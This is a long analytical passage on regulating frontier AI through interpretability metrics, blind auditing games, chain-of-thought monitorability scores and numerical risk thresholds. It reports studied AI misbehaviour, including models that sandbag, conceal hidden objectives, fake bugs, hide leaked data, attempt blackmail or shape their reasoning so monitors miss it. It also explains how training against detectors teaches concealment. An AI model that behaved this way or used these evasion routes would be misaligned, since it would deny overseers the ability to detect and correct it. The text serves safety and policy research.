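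The choice of inputs and baseline can change a score more than a real difference in understanding would. On the sentence with the two names, one widely used method for finding circuits in GPT-2 Small scored 0.03 on the distance measure when it replaced components' values with those from a counterfactual sentence, and 0.29 when it replaced them with average values. Mueller and colleagues expected a difference because they evaluate every circuit with counterfactual replacements. They also note that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to explain how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is easier than explaining how it chooses between Mary and John.

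In tests of what a model's parts compute, MIB also leaves out every example the model gets wrong. That makes sense for studying how a model adds numbers, but a safety regulator would be more interested in the failures.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about regulation in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They identify the central challenge as whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms, and call this "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models". Even researchers with full access to a model's weights therefore cannot give a regulator that assurance.

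Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability is already useful in many settings, and that researchers should judge a finding by whether it leads to a better decision. On that view, a regulator might ask whether a specific finding, such as an internal sign that the model recognised a test, justifies another round of testing. It would not need a figure for the whole model. Existing benchmarks are better suited to this narrower role. A regulator could require a method to beat random circuits and simple alternatives by a stated margin before accepting its findings as evidence. That threshold would apply to the method, so a developer could not pass merely by using a good method on a dangerous model.

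### What a technical standard would have to fix

A standard for such evidence would first have to specify a unit of measurement and a limit on the explanation's size, because each measure described here gives a perfect score to at least one useless explanation. For autoencoders, the unit could be the compute-equivalent of the reconstructed model at a fixed number of latents, with the labels scored separately. For circuits, it could be faithfulness at a fixed share of the network's connections, such as 1 per cent, so that good results for huge circuits could not offset poor results for small ones. For proofs, the standard would have to set both a maximum number of operations and a minimum guarantee.

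The reference inputs must be chosen at least as carefully. Orgad and colleagues observe that many studies examine a model's prediction of a single next token, whereas people use models to write long answers. A regulator would need inputs that include long tasks, dangerous requests in unfamiliar wording and cases where the model failed. It would also have to specify the counterfactual paired with each input, as MIB does. MIB keeps one test set private, with some names and objects absent from the public data, and researchers submit their circuits for others to score. A regulator could do the same to stop developers from fitting their explanations to the test.

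Every developer would have to use the same baselines, and the report should give the raw losses so that anyone can recalculate the score with another baseline. The standard should also require repeated runs, because Orgad and colleagues warn that explanations can vary substantially with the random seed or with minor changes to the input. If five runs produced five different circuits with equal scores, the developer would have to report all five and explain how it chose between them. Orgad and colleagues also want comparisons with simpler methods, because prompting and fine-tuning have often steered models better than interpretability methods have. An interpretability analysis adds little to a safety case if an ordinary test would have revealed the same thing with less effort.

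Drafters should require developers to state the scope of a claim precisely, by naming the layers, behaviours and lengths of text they examined and describing what remained unexplained. Instead of writing "We understand 97 per cent of the model", a developer would have to write something like "At this layer, on passages of up to 64 tokens, our reconstruction predicts text as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute", so that a regulator could see how little the claim covers.

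The amount of computation needed limits what a standard can require. Measuring the effect of each connection exactly means replacing connections one at a time and rerunning the model for each. MIB could do this only for its two smallest models, with about 120 million and 500 million weights, and relied on approximations for the others. A standard for frontier models would have to specify which approximations are acceptable and how developers should check their error, perhaps by measuring a random sample of connections exactly.

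Finally, most of these methods need the model's weights and activations, which companies guard as valuable secrets, so an outside examiner who can only send the model questions cannot run them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy demand the weights. A less intrusive rule could keep the weights on the developer's machines and let the examiner run its own code there. The examiner would still need to be able to choose the inputs, save the activations and confirm that the model it examines is the one the public will get.

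## Tests of whether interpretability tools find hidden faults

A regulator could test the developer's interpretability tools instead of trying to measure understanding. Someone would hide a known fault in a model, and examiners would use the tools to look for it, much as inspectors carry imitation weapons through airport security to test the screeners. These tests would produce a detection rate, which is easier to write into a statute than a score for faithfulness or recovered loss, and they wouldn't require prior agreement on what counts as an explanation.

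The procedure needs two teams and a referee. The red team trains an ordinary model further until it has a specific fault, such as giving slanted advice on one subject. It confirms the fault and usually trains the model not to disclose it. The blue team examines the model for a fixed time without being told the fault, then reports its findings, which the referee compares with the actual fault. The blue team must not know the fault in advance because readings of a model's internals are long and ambiguous, and someone who knows the answer can nearly always find something that fits it.

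### The first blind games

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the automated graders that score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. The game showed that auditors can find a concealed objective, but it is weak evidence of how often they would, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent and all four teams examined the same model.

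The UK AI Security Institute and its partners made the task harder by adding harmless decoys. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to each sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent to each harmless one, and provide evidence that the referee could follow.

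In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept such as deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

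The probes were more useful than the transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but the harmless habits also triggered them. Fine-tuning each model on a single correct answer from the test was most effective, and restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. That matters less to a regulator who wants to know what a model can do and does not have to prove why it scored badly the first time.

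### Questioning the model and looking inside it

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, which can repeat the investigation. The 14 behaviours they planted in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, included flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

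| What the agent could use | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus answers whose opening words the tester supplies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus steering of internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

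The three best tools work without examining the model's internals. They get the model to write something other than a normal reply, which the red team had prepared it for less well. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then inferred the rest of the behavior. These tools did no better than conversation unless a second AI model supplied varied inputs.

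Internal tools raised the agent's average success on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that the researchers had trained more thoroughly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders raised detection of one behaviour, hostility to AI regulation, from one run in 16 to eight, but two of the questioning tools raised it to 15. Steering the models towards honesty hurt the agent's results because the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those.

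Internal methods did not beat questioning in this benchmark, perhaps partly because the investigating agent did not make good use of them. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder displayed features about the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A stronger agent or an experienced person might have followed it up. The best questioning tools need more than a public chat window, because the examiner must be able to write the beginning of the model's answer or bypass the chat format. A law that relied on questioning would have to guarantee that access.

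### Internal evidence from audits of Claude

The strongest recent evidence for examining a model's internals comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which internal pattern generally makes the model more likely to say each word in its vocabulary, now or later. The researchers averaged the effect over 1,000 varied texts so that each pattern reflects a general disposition rather than one conversation. When applied to a running model, the lens produces a ranked list of words that the model may never write.

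They applied it to transcripts from Anthropic's own audits, including the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in software and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in the list as the model changed its plan, and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its own text mentioned deception. Another transcript came from an episode that Anthropic had discussed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor had fed the model false search results about Anthropic, and the model reported something else without mentioning them. A reviewer could not tell why from the transcript alone. The list contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had recognised the results as an attempt to manipulate it.

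The researchers also altered the patterns to see whether they affected behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario designed to tempt it, but in 71 per cent of them it remarked that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed patterns for words such as "fictional" and "scenario", that figure fell to 3 per cent and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This result matters to a safety reviewer, and observing the unaltered model in the same scenario would not have revealed it.

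This is good evidence about particular episodes, but it does not give a detection rate. Most of the transcripts already contained odd behaviour, so the researchers were using the lens to explain a problem that people could see. Gurnee and colleagues also tested two models with planted faults, including the one from the 2025 auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lists for that model even when the question was ordinary arithmetic, and never appeared in the lists for a clean version. But the researchers knew the fault and counted the words that matched it. An examiner who did not know the fault would have seen the same two words among many innocuous ones such as "chat" and "assistant". The researchers caution that the lens finds only concepts that fit a single token, and that it might miss a well-practised bad habit.

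### What finding 18 out of 20 would prove

Suppose a statute requires tools to find 90 per cent of planted faults, and a developer's tools find 18 out of 20. The observed rate is exactly 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent, so the true rate could easily be too low. Even finding 20 out of 20 would only show that the true rate is above about 83 per cent. With 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 82 and 95 per cent.

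These intervals assume that each fault is an independent trial. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so a tool that cannot detect flattery may fail on four models for the same reason. A regulator would need to test tools on many different faults, which take more work to produce than many copies of a few.

A detection rate also means little without a count of false alarms, because a tool that flags every model finds 20 faults out of 20. AuditBench cannot provide that count because every model in it has a fault, and the agent can make nine false accusations in a run and still succeed. A legal test should include clean models with harmless quirks, as the British game did, without telling the examiners how many. If a tool wrongly flagged two of 20 clean models, its estimated false-alarm rate would be 10 per cent, with an interval from about 1 to 32 per cent.

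How much confidence a pass justifies depends on both rates. Suppose regulators examine 1,000 model versions, 50 of which have a serious hidden fault, and their tools wrongly flag 10 per cent of the clean ones. The table compares tools that find 90 per cent of real faults with tools that find 30 per cent.

| | Tools find 90% | Tools find 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions flagged | 45 | 15 |
| Clean versions flagged | 95 | 95 |
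| Faulty versions passed | 5 | 35 |
| Share of passed versions that are faulty | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Before any examination, 5 per cent of the versions were faulty. Among versions that pass the better tools, the share falls to 0.6 per cent, which makes a pass very useful evidence, but among those that pass the worse tools it is still 3.9 per cent. In both cases most alarms are false, so a flag should lead to further investigation before a ban.

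### Planted faults and natural ones

A tool that finds planted faults in laboratory tests could still miss faults that arise in ordinary training. Red teams usually plant a fault by briefly training a model on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such training alters a small, readable part of the model's internal activity, whereas a fault that developed over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. Their own results also suggest that the way a model acquires a fault affects how easily it is found. Models that learned behaviours from documents describing them were easier to audit than models that learned the same behaviours from examples.

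Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that came to underperform for its own purposes might plan the deception in its chain of thought, which would make it easier to detect. It might also resist attempts to bring out its ability, and so be harder to detect. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so researchers cannot reliably convert a detection rate for planted faults into one for natural faults.

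Testers can reduce the gap by letting faults develop instead of writing them in. The other planted-fault model that Gurnee and colleagues examined was first trained on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. It then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning in realistic coding environments, and began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as a coding agent. A regulator could collect models of this kind. It could also require developers to hand over rejected versions of their models, whose faults are as natural as any available, though they would still be faults that somebody had noticed.

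### Chain-of-thought monitorability

Reading what a model writes while it reasons takes much less work than decoding its activations, and a regulator could score how much it reveals. OpenAI's researchers introduced a set of tests for this in December 2025 and later released most of them. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second model, the monitor, answers questions about what the first one did. In one kind of test, the researchers add a hint to a problem, and the monitor judges whether the hint influenced the answer. In another, the monitor works out which steps the model took. In a third, it predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

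The score, called g-mean², is essentially the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72. Guessing by coin toss scores 0.25. The measure penalises false alarms, so flagging every case scores zero.

A model can score well on monitorability without writing down everything it computes. If it skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, its written reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that can multiply can still follow it. Guan and colleagues therefore prefer monitorability to faithfulness, which they consider too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure.

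Chance can distort the results of the hint tests. Researchers run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 without, and count it only if the hinted answer is more common with the hint. Random variation makes a hint that has no effect look effective about half the time, and the monitor's score then drops because it missed an influence that did not exist. This caused a false fall in monitorability on the sandbagging test during one of OpenAI's large training runs. The researchers now use 60 per cent of the test runs to choose the problems and the rest to calculate the score, and they withhold the result when too few problems qualify. A statute that halted training whenever the score dropped would have stopped that training run unnecessarily.

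According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every test. In some cases a hint shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible, independent justification that did not mention the hint.

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September, Astra followed instructions about what its chain of thought should look like 60.9 per cent of the time for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When told not to reason about a history question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI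 found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text, so the danger may be limited to misbehaviour that needs little thought. Even so, OpenAI concludes that the findings reinforce the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### Legible reasoning that misleads

A legal test would make these weaknesses worse if it rewarded reasoning for being clear. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Both are worth tracking, but a text could score well on both while leaving out the actual cause of the answer. For example, a model might recommend a drug because the patient said she wanted it, but write three sound clinical reasons. A doctor could follow those reasons and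 reach the same answer from them. Emmons and colleagues say their method should complement adversarial tests, not replace them.

OpenAI's measure compares the monitor's verdict with what happened, so a merely plausible explanation is less likely to score well. But a model can also score higher because it is worse at concealing what it did. This is partly why Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor could see only a model's actions. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures and were equally willing to conceal the leak, but Astra hid the figures in conspicuous blocks of code and Sol hid them more subtly.

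A regulator would also have to decide how high the score must be. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) acknowledges that it is unclear what level would be enough for safety. OpenAI has promised not to accept a decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. That promise is structured like a legal threshold, but a statute would have to specify the limit.

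A minimum score might also influence how companies design models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation before producing any text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. A legal minimum could provide one, as long as it applied to the complete monitoring system. A sensitive monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all of the sabotage that OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide.

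### Training against the detector

Any of these tests can stop working once developers use it in training. Suppose a developer lowers the model's reward whenever a detector flags misbehaviour. Training can restore the reward by removing the misbehaviour or by changing it so that the detector misses it. Both results earn the same reward, so the procedure does not favour removing the fault over hiding it. If hiding it requires a smaller change to the weights, training may well produce that result first.

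AuditBench trained its models against questions that had previously produced confessions. The models then confessed far less often but still had the planted behaviours. In the hardest group, the agent's average success across all the tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points.

The same thing can happen by accident. OpenAI discovered that its graders had seen and scored some models' chains of thought during training, which it tries to avoid. Redwood Research's review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, found OpenAI's follow-up largely reassuring about the risk of deploying those models. It still estimated a chance of around 3 per cent that the training had taught the models to leave concerning things, such as power-seeking aims, out of their reasoning, in which case researchers would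 have lost a warning sign without knowing it.

Ordinary training on text can also alter what the lens displays. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when somebody interrupted its work. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens during uninterrupted work too, and the model behaved better. Removing those patterns reversed most of the improvement, so in this case the reading reflected a real change. But a developer under pressure to pass a test might find a way to alter the display alone.

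A law based on detection would therefore have to withhold some detectors and planted faults from developers, and limit repeated attempts. If each retrained version of a faulty model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a secret test by luck, a developer that submits five versions has a 67 per cent chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.8⁵), even without training on the test. Regulators should require a record of every attempt and examine a corrected model with a detector other than the one that caught the fault.

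### Amodei and Nanda on what to expect

How much weight a statute should give such tests depends partly on how good the tools can become. In his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", Amodei argued that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. He compared the aim to "a highly precise and accurate MRI" (quoted in Reece, 2025). He wanted Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*.

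Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he did not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, whether by interpretability or anything else. One of his reasons bears directly on a duty to demonstrate safety. Researchers can find evidence of a deceptive mechanism, but to prove that none exists they would have to know that they had not missed one. He asked whether that would take understanding 90 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99. He still wanted investment in interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

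Some readers thought *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* set the bar too high. One argued that developers need only learn whether a model's level of deception is high and rising or low and falling, which doesn't require a complete inventory. Another doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince anyone else that the model was deceptive, which would be a serious problem for a regulator who has to defend a decision in court.

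Nanda has since moved further from the goal of complete understanding. In December 2025 he wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now judges its work by measurable tasks tied to safety. He cited Anthropic's research on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, in which simply adjusting internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective. Anthropic has also moved in a practical direction by using its lens in real audits, although the lens is approximate and incomplete, according to the 2026 paper.

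Amodei's target date has nearly arrived, and the public results fall short of his target. The best tool in AuditBench found 58 per cent of planted faults with ten guesses allowed, in models much smaller than frontier models. A stronger investigator would probably do better, and companies may have better tools than they publish. But a legislature that required a 90 per cent detection rate now would be relying on tools that nobody has publicly shown to exist. It could instead require developers to take part in blind tests and publish both error rates. It could then set a pass mark once several independent teams had reached it on faults that nobody had planted.

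## Why numerical thresholds are hard to set and to prove

A tool that finds 90 per cent of hidden faults does not determine how much danger the public should accept from a model that passes. Some researchers want the law to set a numerical limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe. Legislators would have to choose the limit, and developers would have to show that their models meet it. These are separate problems, because people could agree on a limit of one in a million without being able to tell whether a model is below it. They could also measure a model's abilities precisely and still disagree about how much risk those abilities justify.

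### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might forbid releasing a model that would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people by more than one in 10,000. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through the production of a known virus, regardless of how many people would try it. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are capability thresholds.

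*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out how risk thresholds and capability thresholds could work together, and favours risk thresholds in principle. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company compare cyberattacks with pandemics and spend its safety budget where it does most good. Committing to a limit before seeing the estimate also prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable. But the estimates are unreliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from and nobody holds all the relevant knowledge. Developers know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

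Capability tests are less uncertain than risk estimates, so Koessler and colleagues recommend choosing a risk threshold first and deriving the capability threshold from it. This requires a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm. Suppose that 50 novices a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about one in 20,000. If the law lets AI add one in 10,000 to that chance, each novice's chance can rise to three in a million, so the capability threshold is the ability to triple a novice's chance of success.

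If 500 people try each year, the same limit allows each person's chance to rise by only a fifth. The capability threshold therefore depends heavily on how many people try, which has nothing to do with the model and which nobody knows well. In the laboratory trial of novices, the interval for AI's effect on a typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62. If that result carried over to a whole attack, it would rule out a tripling but not a rise of a fifth.

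For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not yet determine them. They observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was, which can make a capability threshold too strict. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the acceptable level of risk. A year later, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) still found no cybersecurity benchmark whose scores corresponded to a concrete threat, such as the ability to carry out a ransomware attack without human help.

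### How other industries chose their limits

Several industries already use numerical limits. The figures below for airliners and British nuclear plants come from Koessler and colleagues' survey. The American nuclear goal comes from a 1986 Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy, and the workplace figures come from 2001 guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
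|---|---|---|
| US airliners | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US nuclear plants | Prompt death of somebody living nearby | 0.1 per cent of the person's risk from all other accidents |
| UK workplaces | Death of a worker | Unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 a year; broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million |

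The aviation limit came from accident records. Airliners were having roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one such accident per ten million flight-hours from all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided by 100 to get the limit for each.

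An aircraft would need to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, so manufacturers cannot test for this limit directly. Instead, they calculate the risk from service records of how often parts such as pumps and generators fail. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation works because engineers understand how pumps fail and keep using the same designs for long enough to collect the records.

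Even with these advantages, the calculations can be wrong. American regulators use a target of no more than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total and at least five had melted down, about one every 2,900 years. American regulators did not oversee many of those reactors, so this doesn't show that American plants missed the target. But one tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns, and a calculation that treated the reactors as independent would not have accounted for that.

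Frontier AI developers have much less evidence for setting or proving a numerical threshold. No catastrophe of the kind that American bills describe has happened, researchers cannot yet identify the mechanism inside a model that would cause one, and companies replace their models every few months.

Precedents do not settle which number to choose either. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual, and that most seem to have copied their limits from each other. But the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, so a legislature could cite precedent for limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

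The alternative is to weigh costs against benefits from scratch, which few regulators have done systematically. Maritime regulators calculated airlines' revenue per death caused by aviation, using revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific advance can be worth far more to the public than the developer earns from it. The FRONTIER Act's benefit-over-risk test would face the same problem.

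A limit also means little until the law specifies what it covers. American rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards. A later version set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, nearly the same total. An AI statute would have to divide the risk among companies as well as hazards. If a country will accept a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from AI, and five developers each release four models a year, an equal share is one in 20,000 per model. Every share would have to shrink when another developer entered the market.

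### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which that probability is 5 per cent.

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The table applies this bound to a model that people use a billion times a day.

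| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A statute has to define the failure as carefully as the rate. At a rate of one in a million, a system that gives a billion responses a day would fail 1,000 times a day. That would be a disaster if each failure gave somebody usable instructions for a weapon, but it would hardly matter if each were a rude remark.

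The test can also fail models that are safe enough. A model whose true failure rate is half the one-in-a-million limit has only a 22 per cent chance of completing three million tests without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, its true rate would have to be nearly 60 times below the limit. Regulators could allow some failures in a larger sample. If they allowed one, the bound would be about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million tests.

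Somebody also has to judge the results. A person who spent a minute on each of three million answers would need 25 working years. An automatic grader would be much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, people would still have to check 300 answers. If the grader always missed one kind of failure, the model could pass no matter how often it failed that way.

Software engineers ran into this limit long before frontier AI. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined whether anyone could demonstrate extremely low failure rates for complex software. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the work. They considered testing, trends in reliability as programmers fix bugs, mathematical models of a system's structure,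 and arguments from good engineering practice. None of these was enough on its own, and combining them justified somewhat more confidence, but not enough to demonstrate such low failure rates.

They showed that if somebody begins with no strong opinion about a system, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is about an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. Anyone who concludes from those 1,000 hours that the system will probably run for a billion must have been almost convinced of this before the test began. For a frontier model, that prior conviction would have to come from understanding how the model works, and measures of understanding cannot yet support it.

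Regulators certified software-controlled airliners anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes an official of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, who admitted that the agency had been unable to verify the Airbus A320's software fully. Aviation rules generally require manufacturers to follow a rigorous process for developing software, rather than to estimate the probability that it contains a fatal bug. The one-in-a-billion limit is therefore a questionable model for AI, because aviation does not apply it to software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles AI.

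### Attackers, new uses and updates

The 3/n bound assumes that tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. Attackers break the first assumption because they do not choose their prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards. Three million random tests have about a 97 per cent chance of missing all such prompts. But once somebody finds one and posts it online, thousands of people can use it, and it may work every time.

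Ordinary use also changes. If customers start sending ten times as many questions about chemistry, the failure rate may rise even though the model is the same. A developer may also have tested its model one answer at a time, while customers let it run their software for days. A low failure rate per answer does not guarantee a low rate per week of work. Test results are even less representative of ordinary use if the model detects tests and behaves better in them.

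Strictly speaking, an update creates a different model, so the count of clean tests starts again from zero. A developer that updated its model every month would need 36 million clean tests a year to keep showing a failure rate below one in a million. A regulator could give credit for earlier tests if the developer showed that the update had changed very little, but that would be hard to show without understanding what the update did inside the model.

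Researchers can learn more from each test by looking at probabilities as well as answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate how likely a dangerous answer was even when the model gave a safe one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calculates this probability for each query in a sample and studies how the highest probabilities grow as the sample gets larger. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, a million queries will include one with a 1 per cent chance of producing the dangerous answer.

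The paper reports that such forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had examined. A test of a million queries could therefore be informative about a billion. This improves on 2024 work by Wu and Hilton, which estimated how often a model would produce one particular token in response to artificial prompts. However, the method still assumes that later queries resemble the earlier ones, so it is better suited to accidents in ordinary use than to deliberate attacks.

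### Multiplying out a risk

Testing a model cannot show how many people will try to misuse it or how much damage they will do. Risk models combine test results with estimates of these quantities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents models for nine kinds of cyberattack, and its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. For each scenario, the researchers estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. They then choose indicators such as benchmark scores, estimate how a given score would change each factor in the risk model, and combine the estimates.

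The central calculation multiplies the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the harm from each success. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Damage from each success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected damage a year | $200 million | $1.2 billion |

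No single factor more than doubles, but the total rises sixfold. A test of the model's hacking skill would help estimate only the chance of success, and perhaps the number of attempts. A risk model can also show which skill to test. As *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* explains, researchers might find that attackers without AI nearly always fail at one step, such as moving through a large codebase. AI help with that step would then matter far more than help with the others.

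Suppose the plausible values around the figures in the table run from 95 to 950 for the number of groups, and from 1.3 to 12.6 per cent for their chance of success with AI. Each range is tenfold, but the expected damage ranges a hundredfold, from $120 million a year with both at their lowest to $12 billion with both at their highest.

The two factors are unlikely to be extreme at the same time. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each factor many thousands of times and records each product. If the factors are unrelated, each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each tenfold range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the 90 per cent range for the damage is about $240 million to $6.1 billion. The median is $1.2 billion, but a few very bad outcomes raise the mean to nearly $2 billion. With a limit of $1.5 billion, the model would pass on the median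 and fail on the mean, so a statute would have to specify which figure counts.

A legal threshold would also have to specify the baseline from which added risk is measured. Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting the absolute risk that AI adds to existing dangers. In the example, AI adds $1 billion in damage a year. But if rival models have already raised the damage to $700 million a year, the new model adds only $500 million. Each company could then justify its own release by pointing to its rivals' models, and the total risk could keep rising even though every release met the limit.

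Experts supply most of the inputs, and they can disagree widely. In a forecasting tournament that ran in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among forecasters with outstanding records was 0.38 per cent, an eightfold difference that remained after months of debate. A risk model does not remove such disagreement and may hide it. In the cyber study, four experts helped refine the list of scenarios, but only one reviewed each baseline model, so the baselines do not show how much experts would have disagreed.

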